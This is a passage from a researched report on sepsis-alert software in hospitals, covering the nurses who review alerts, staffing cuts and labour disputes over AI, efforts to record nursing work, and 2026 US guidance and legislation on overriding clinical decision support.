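In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested one such system in 2022 at an adult emergency department with about 90,000 visits a year. Managers set the basic rota weeks ahead from average demand. A day before each shift, the software used newer information, such as the number of patients in the department and the weather forecast, to recommend how many extra nurses to call in at higher pay. The researchers compared 57 days of the old practice with 69 days of the new one.

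The hourly cost of nursing fell by $162, equivalent to $1.4 million a year. Average waiting time rose by about four minutes, from 0.49 to 0.55 hours, and the length of patients' visits did not change significantly. The department employed 53 nurses at the start of the experiment, down from 60 at the start of the comparison period, and the number with more than five years' experience fell from 18 to 13.

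Hu and colleagues conclude that the system saved money without harming patient flow, but much of the saving may have come from nursing slots that nobody filled. In their data, the department averaged about 21.1 nurses at any time under the old practice and 18.6 under the new one, but staffing during the experiment was about 3.5 nurses below the software's recommendation. The recommendation must therefore have averaged about 22, which is more than the department had before. Managers reported that they could not find enough nurses for 41% of the 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. shifts.

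The trial measured costs, waiting times and how long patients stayed, but not sepsis treatment, deaths or how quickly staff responded to alerts. It therefore can't show whether the department lost anything by running with fewer experienced nurses. It is an example of how a cut can look successful on the measures a hospital has chosen.

### How cuts could weaken the check

A surge can increase the number of alerts and reduce the time for reviewing them at once, and the two changes together do more damage than either would alone. For one nurse, with alerts arriving at random and reviews varying in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from an alert to a finished review:

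time = 1 / (reviews the nurse can do per hour − alerts per hour)

The starting workload and the 20% cut in the nurse's capacity in the table are invented. The 43% rise in alerts comes from the pandemic study by Wong and colleagues.

| Situation | Possible reviews per hour | Alerts per hour | Average time to a finished review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 4 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| More alerts | 4 | 2.86 | 53 minutes |
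| Less capacity | 3.2 | 2 | 50 minutes |
| Both | 3.2 | 2.86 | Almost 3 hours |

Either change alone adds less than 25 minutes to the wait, but both together add nearly two and a half hours. The formula assumes that the surge lasts long enough for a queue to build up and that the nurse reviews every alert with the usual care. In practice, a nurse would probably skim records or skip alerts, which would shorten the wait but let more mistakes through. Staffing on an average day is therefore a poor guide to whether the check will work on a bad day.

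Cuts also remove knowledge that the hospital never recorded. At Duke, nurses had learned which details a physician would ask for and when not to phone, and they had spent months becoming familiar voices to the emergency physicians. Software moves between hospitals more easily. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but nurses at a new hospital would still have to build those relationships, as would nurses hired to replace experienced ones whose jobs had been cut.

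The predictions can also become less accurate, because nurses on a short-staffed ward have less time for the measurements and notes that models such as CONCERN rely on. No study described here has tested this by reducing staff.

Hospitals could miss all of this if they monitored only the model's accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and 20 of them would develop organ failure from sepsis if nobody acted. With a nurse's help, physicians treat five of the 20 early enough to prevent it. If the hospital counts a patient as having sepsis only after organ failure, it records 15 correct alerts, for a PPV of 15%. Without the nurse, all 20 develop organ failure, which raises the PPV to 20% and makes the model appear to have improved.

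Park and Newbold describe a similar risk for nursing work in general. They argue that automation removes the tasks a hospital records, while much of nurses' coordination happens between those tasks. Measured workload could then fall along with a ward's ability to catch deteriorating patients. They present this as a hypothesis that would be refuted if, after a hospital adopted the software, workload fell while missed care, deaths from treatable complications and the speed of calls for help stayed the same or improved. Few hospitals could run this test now, because it needs a record of how nurses spent their time before the software arrived.

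### Layoffs, strikes and AI substitutes

In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections, Scientific American reports. It was the largest nurses' strike in the city's history, according to The Chief's *NYSNA slams hospital's firing of three nurses just before strike* (2026). Two months earlier, members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) had told a city council committee that large private hospitals were spending on AI while their units were short of nurses.

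The contract that followed the strike soon led to another dispute. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses in the summer, and TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports the union's claim that AI-powered software directly caused the layoffs. Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse and union officer, called the layoffs a violation of the new contract in *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026), which says the contract included explicit protections against automation. This is one side's account of a labour dispute, and even if it is right about why the nurses lost their jobs, it does not show what happened to patients afterwards.

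An Ohio hospital's plan is closer to removing an intermediary. Telemetry technicians watch patients' heart rhythms on a bank of monitors and tell the bedside nurse when something looks wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reports that Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center plans to replace dozens of these technicians with technology that sends patient data directly to caregivers. The hospital says the change will "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and make care more responsive.

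The hospital may be right that a direct message saves time, since a technician has to notice the problem and then reach the nurse. But a technician can recognise when a loose electrode has caused an alarm and avoid disturbing the nurse. Wilkins warns that removing technicians could worsen alarm fatigue, and quotes a patient's relative who had heard from several nurses that they expected more work. Nobody can know yet who is right, but the hospital could find out by recording how many alarms reach each nurse, and how long nurses take to respond to dangerous rhythms, before and after the technicians leave.

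At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya has taken over a nursing task. It phones patients who are about to have narrowed heart arteries opened, gives them instructions and answers their questions. The laboratory's director told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about 40 hours a month, or a little over a quarter of one full-time job, based on the figure of about 147 hours a month that Cimiotti and colleagues use. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the 200 hours do not allow for this checking, the saving is smaller.

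*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes more fully how work moves instead of disappearing. Its fictional nurse, Susan, leaves one patient because a virtual nurse she has never met sends her to another, and later she corrects AI-written summaries and orders. Wells and Park describe her shift as a composite of real nurses' experiences, and they held focus groups to learn which tools nurses encounter. The composite can show what these jobs involve, but not how many nurses have a day like Susan's. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often give nurses no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

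Other cuts have no reported connection with AI. Mass General Brigham began cutting jobs in clinical and operational programmes in October 2026, when it was more than $300 million behind budget, according to Landi (2026), in *Mass General Brigham cuts jobs impacting clinical, operational programs*. A shortfall that large is a real reason to look for savings, even for a hospital system that values its nurses. In the same month Northwell Health, which employs more than 100,000 people in New York, laid off what it called a limited number of workers. It did not specify where, according to Ocasio (2026), in *Northwell Health lays off 'limited number' of workers across the organization*. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the layoffs included people who checked alerts or kept the data current.

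Some hospitals are adding such roles while others cut them. In a 2025 survey of American hospitals, 36% had a sepsis coordinator, up from 33%, according to CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, so most had no such position to cut. About a third of hospitals had support from data, information technology and quality improvement staff, also slightly more than before.

### The case for doing without an intermediary

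A hospital could reasonably argue that nurse intermediaries make up for the weaknesses of early software. Nurses at Duke reviewed charts because most alerts were false and none came with an explanation. If alerts became accurate enough and came with explanations, a phone call from another unit might only add delay.

There is some evidence for alerts that don't pass through a nurse first. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where a hospital had an alert system. CONCERN reduced deaths without anyone assigned to screen its output. But the pooled figure compares having an alert system with not having one, so it can't show that a direct alert works as well as one that passes through a nurse.

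A more accurate model would leave an intermediary with little to filter only if it produced far fewer false alerts, and a good AUC does not guarantee that. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.86, but at the chosen threshold it caught 62% of the sepsis patients and produced about six false alerts for every true one. For half its alerts to be correct without missing any more patients, it would have to flag about 2% of the patients who don't have sepsis instead of 12%, which would cut false alerts by more than 80%.

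Software may also take over the chart review. Scientific American describes ChatEHR, a tool at Stanford that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. One physician said it found buried information that helped a team reach a definitive diagnosis for a patient with cancer. A similar tool could attach the relevant history and notes to each sepsis alert, which would do much of the work Duke's nurses did before they phoned. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that an alert should identify the signals that triggered it. The Duke Regional pages already do this for patients who meet the definition of sepsis.

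Neither improvement helps when the physician is busy resuscitating another patient, or when nobody has given an antibiotic that a physician ordered. The reminder pages that Leisman and colleagues tested solved only part of the second problem, though software could keep taking over more of this follow-up. Linda Aiken, a nurse-staffing researcher whom Park and Newbold cite, said in 2018 that she could not name a technology that had saved nurses time. Park and Newbold doubt that this will hold for systems that act without an operator.

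The strongest support for removing the intermediary would be a trial that sent the same alerts through a nurse in some hospitals and directly to physicians in others, and found that direct alerts were not meaningfully worse. If 60% of sepsis patients got antibiotics on time when alerts went through a nurse, the trial would need about 1,500 sepsis patients in each group to rule out a fall of more than five percentage points, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Investigators would also have to measure needless treatment and the time physicians and bedside nurses spent on alerts, since direct delivery could shift the intermediary's work to them. The trial would have to include very busy weeks, because a physician who answers every page on a quiet day may not do so when the department is full.

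## Whether the work should be written down, staffed and paid for

A trial comparing nurse intermediaries with direct alerts would take years, and hospitals that buy prediction models have to write budgets and job descriptions before it ends. Recording the work requires less evidence than paying for it. A hospital can record who reviews alerts before anyone knows whether the reviews save lives, and those records are needed to find out. A permanent post is harder to justify because rapid response nurses made little difference in the St. Louis and Stanford trials.

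### The case for counting the work

When organisations restructure, they often eliminate valuable work that nobody has recorded. Nardi explains that the new plan allots no time or staff to it because the planners don't know it exists. Her example is Apple's corporate library, which the company closed during budget cuts. An executive who toured it in 1997 remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Like nurse intermediaries, librarians find, sort and interpret information that someone else could in principle get directly.

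Bowker and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation cannot evaluate or reward work that its information systems leave out, so even poorly measured work tends to take priority over unmeasured work. Duke's report on Sepsis Watch has this gap, since its 8,000-hour estimate does not separate out the nurses' reviews and calls. A hospital that budgeted from the report could pay for the software and engineers but not the nurses, and end up with only part of what Duke had.

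The missing hours could be substantial. If each of the roughly 21 patients flagged per day took 20 minutes of a nurse's time (an invented figure), the work would take 7 hours a day, or about one and a half full-time nurses over a year. Keeping one nurse on duty day and night solely for alerts would take about five full-time nurses. A hospital that gives the work to nurses already on shift avoids paying for extra staff, but those nurses have less time for their other work.

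### The case against a full record

Managers can also use a record against the staff it describes. To make nurses' work visible, a hospital has to choose what *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* calls indicators, such as the number of calls or the minutes before each one. Nardi writes that Star and Strauss warned that technologies such as smart badges could let employers monitor and measure even highly creative work. In another article in the same journal issue, Libby Bishop points out that staff use small deceptions and vagueness to smooth feelings and rearrange their day. A Duke nurse who waited for a better moment to phone a physician relied on this kind of freedom.

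*Making work visible* (Suchman, 2016), a reprint of a 1995 article, treats every description of work as an interpretation that serves particular interests. AcaWiki's summary of the original gives some of its examples. Airline ground staff track planes to coordinate with each other, and managers use the same information to evaluate the staff. Lawyers at one firm thought a task was simple, but the paralegals who did it had to make complex interpretations. Suchman argued that people further from the work oversimplify it more easily.

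Duke's weekly reports already included the median time that patients stayed on the app's Triage page, which could help a committee find delays. If managers made this figure a target, a nurse could meet it by phoning the physician before the blood results came back, or while the physician was resuscitating someone else. The wait would get shorter, but the calls would be less useful. The green tick at Erasmus MC had a similar weakness, since at first it appeared even for care plans that contained no prevention.

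According to AcaWiki's summary, Suchman regards being able to describe one's own work as a form of power, and wants descriptions to come from close knowledge of how people do it. She did not conclude that work should stay invisible, and her criticism therefore applies more to a checklist written by a distant manager than to a record that nurses help to design. Leaving the work unrecorded can also harm patients. A nurse's habit of delaying certain calls may be good judgment or a mistake, and a hospital can't find out which if it doesn't know about the habit.

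### A test case: the Nursing Interventions Classification

Nurses have already tried to put their work on record. The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), developed by a team in Iowa, is a standard list of what nurses do for patients. Bowker and Star studied the project in the 1990s with Stefan Timmermans. The original list had 336 interventions, each with a label, a definition, activities and background reading. "Cough Enhancement", for example, groups activities that help a patient breathe. The Iowa team wanted hospitals to be able to count nursing work and researchers to compare it between institutions.

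A list that divides nursing into tasks also helps an administrator decide which tasks to give to lower-paid staff. Joanne McCloskey, one of NIC's two main architects, accepted this risk. She thought nurses should face the questions about cost and accountability that physicians had long had to answer.

The team reduced the danger by leaving parts of the classification vague. It standardised the name and definition of each intervention but let hospitals make modest changes to the activities. The list included humour without a protocol, so nurses had to decide when a joke counted as care. Bowker and colleagues admired this restraint because it let nurses show that they had carried out an intervention without having to follow a script.

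NIC was less successful with coordination. The team initially defined an intervention as direct care and left administrative care out of the first two editions, partly because it wanted people to see nursing as a hands-on clinical discipline. A rapid response nurse's call to another department about a patient the nurse had never met would have fitted that definition poorly. A list that looks complete can make such work even harder to see. Bowker and colleagues note that omissions are difficult to prove, because the records contain only what the list has a category for.

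The records could also be inaccurate. The implementation team sometimes suspected nurses of picking whatever option appeared on the screen instead of searching for the right term. Nurses at one test site said learning the system made them feel they had gone from experts to novices.

The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) now includes an estimated time for each intervention, but the review summarised by Encyclopedia.pub found inconclusive evidence for using it to measure nurses' workload. One edition also lists the level of education needed for each task. Administrators could use this information to time nurses or move tasks to less qualified staff, while nurse managers could use it to ask for more nurses. Bowker and colleagues present reassigning tasks as a risk but do not report a hospital that used NIC to do so.

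NIC's compromise would suit alert reviews well. A hospital could record that a nurse reviewed an alert, how long the review took, what the nurse decided and what happened to the patient, without prescribing how to read the chart or talk to the physician. The hospital would also need a rule on who may see individual nurses' times. Otherwise, nurses would have a reason to record whatever looked best, and the hospital would learn less about the work.

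### What a staffing ratio cannot register

Some governments and hospitals set a minimum ratio of nurses to patients, such as one to four. Park and Newbold argue that such a ratio can't measure the work that AI adds or removes. Suppose software on one ward drafts notes and saves each nurse 60 minutes a shift, but checking the drafts takes 20 minutes. A second ward has the same software and a sepsis model, whose alerts take each nurse another 45 minutes. Each nurse on the first ward gains 40 minutes and each nurse on the second loses 5, yet both wards report one nurse to four patients. Hospitals usually record the software as an equipment purchase, so their staffing data don't show the difference either.

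Park and Newbold also think ratios protect patients in a way people rarely mention, by limiting how many patients one person's mistake can affect. If nurses caring for 300 patients had an independent 1% chance each day of missing a sign in each patient, they would miss the sign in about three patients a day on average. If one system had a 1% chance each day of missing the sign in all 300, the average would be the same, but the system would miss nobody on most days and everyone about once in 100 days.

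Their main concern is "agentic" software, which carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. They say their argument does not apply to most clinical AI in use today, which is narrow and supervised, so a sepsis alert mostly falls outside it. But the example of the two wards doesn't depend on software acting alone. An ordinary alert can also fail for many patients at once, as when the data feeding Sepsis Watch stopped updating.

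Park and Newbold would supplement ratios rather than abolish them. They propose that nurse leaders:

- keep a register of what each system is set to optimise, who approved it and which nursing tasks it has taken over;
- measure how long tasks take before the software arrives, and again afterwards;
- treat oversight of the software as work and provide staff for it;
- check whether missed care holds steady or rises while measured workload falls.

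Park and Newbold also want hospitals to record which units use AI, so that researchers can test their argument. They say they would be wrong if the link between staffing and patient outcomes turned out to be the same in units that use a lot of AI and units that use little. They concede that AI may add to nurses' work, as earlier technologies did, and that staffing ratios could then remain useful for another 20 years.

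The second proposal is the most urgent, because a hospital must take the baseline measurement before the software is in use. It is also the most open to Suchman's criticism. Timing a sample of shifts and reporting results for the whole ward would give the hospital its baseline without producing a score for each nurse.

### What current guidance asks of hospitals

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) observe in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear who in the United States should set the rules for hospital AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. The guidance they discuss comes from the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes companies.

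*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends that hospitals appoint someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI, train the staff who use each tool, and decide who monitors its performance. It recommends more frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions. The guidance covers a good part of the technical upkeep, including keeping data current, but not naming the nurse who will review alerts or giving that nurse time to do it. A hospital could therefore follow all of it and still leave alerts to whoever is free.

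The guidance does not bind hospitals either. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes it as voluntary, and the certification programme the Joint Commission plans to build on it will be voluntary too.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself when it counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which software qualifies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. The FDA removed a statement that software meant to support time-critical decisions could not be exempt. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that this changed little, because the FDA's examples still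 treat such software as a device. According to CITI Program, those examples include sepsis alerts. Duke's team had arranged for Sepsis Watch to count as decision support, but a hospital buying a similar tool now should not assume that it is exempt.

The FDA recognises that people can rely too heavily on software, especially when time is short. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the agency stresses in its guidance that clinicians need to review recommendations independently. That review takes staff time, but the guidance is about classifying software and does not set staffing requirements for hospitals. The guidance is non-binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes, although the device law behind it binds manufacturers.

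### Laws and contracts on overriding an alert

California came close to giving staff a binding right to override. The California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a bill that would have required hospitals to tell everyone who uses a decision-support system that staff providing direct care may override it based on their own judgment. Such a notice might have settled the disagreement between Melissa Beebe and UC Davis over whether a nurse could skip the sepsis protocol. It might not have covered Duke's rapid response nurses, because they worked from another unit and it was unclear whether they provided direct care in the emergency department. National Nurses United, which supported the bill, said the bill would also protect staff from retaliation for overriding unsafe outputs.

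The bill would also have made it harder to turn a nurse into a moral crumple zone. CalMatters' *AB 2575* explains that a developer or hospital sued over harm from the software could not have argued that a worker's failure to override it ended its own liability. If Adam Hart had worked in California under this rule and given the fluids, and they had harmed his patient, the hospital could not have argued that his failure to refuse ended its liability.

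Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 but signed two others, AB 1979 and SB 503. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) concludes that professional judgment stays with the clinician but that protection for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. A right to use professional judgment also does not guarantee clinicians the time to use it. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor also approved limits on using AI to monitor workers, which might reduce one of the risks of recording nurses' work.

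Other states have mostly legislated on different matters. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law. One new law, in Washington State, reserves nursing titles and nursing services for licensed humans, according to *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (Nodell, 2026). It prohibits a company from calling its chatbot a nurse, but it does not require hospitals to employ nurses to check alerts.

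The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026), a bill sent to committee in February, would put AI decision support under a registered nurse's control, but it doesn't specify how many nurses a tool needs. It would also make violations of its AI rules grounds for disciplining a nurse, so a nurse with too little time to check the software could end up with more responsibility without more help. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) aims to protect professionals who override AI outputs, but as a bill it has no legal force.

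A union contract, such as the New York nurses' agreement at the centre of the Montefiore dispute, binds the hospital that signs it. But protecting jobs from automation doesn't necessarily protect the time for this work, since a hospital could keep every nurse and give each more alerts to check. A contract could instead limit alerts per nurse, as Duke's developers did informally when they set the alert threshold, and specify who takes over when a nurse is busy.
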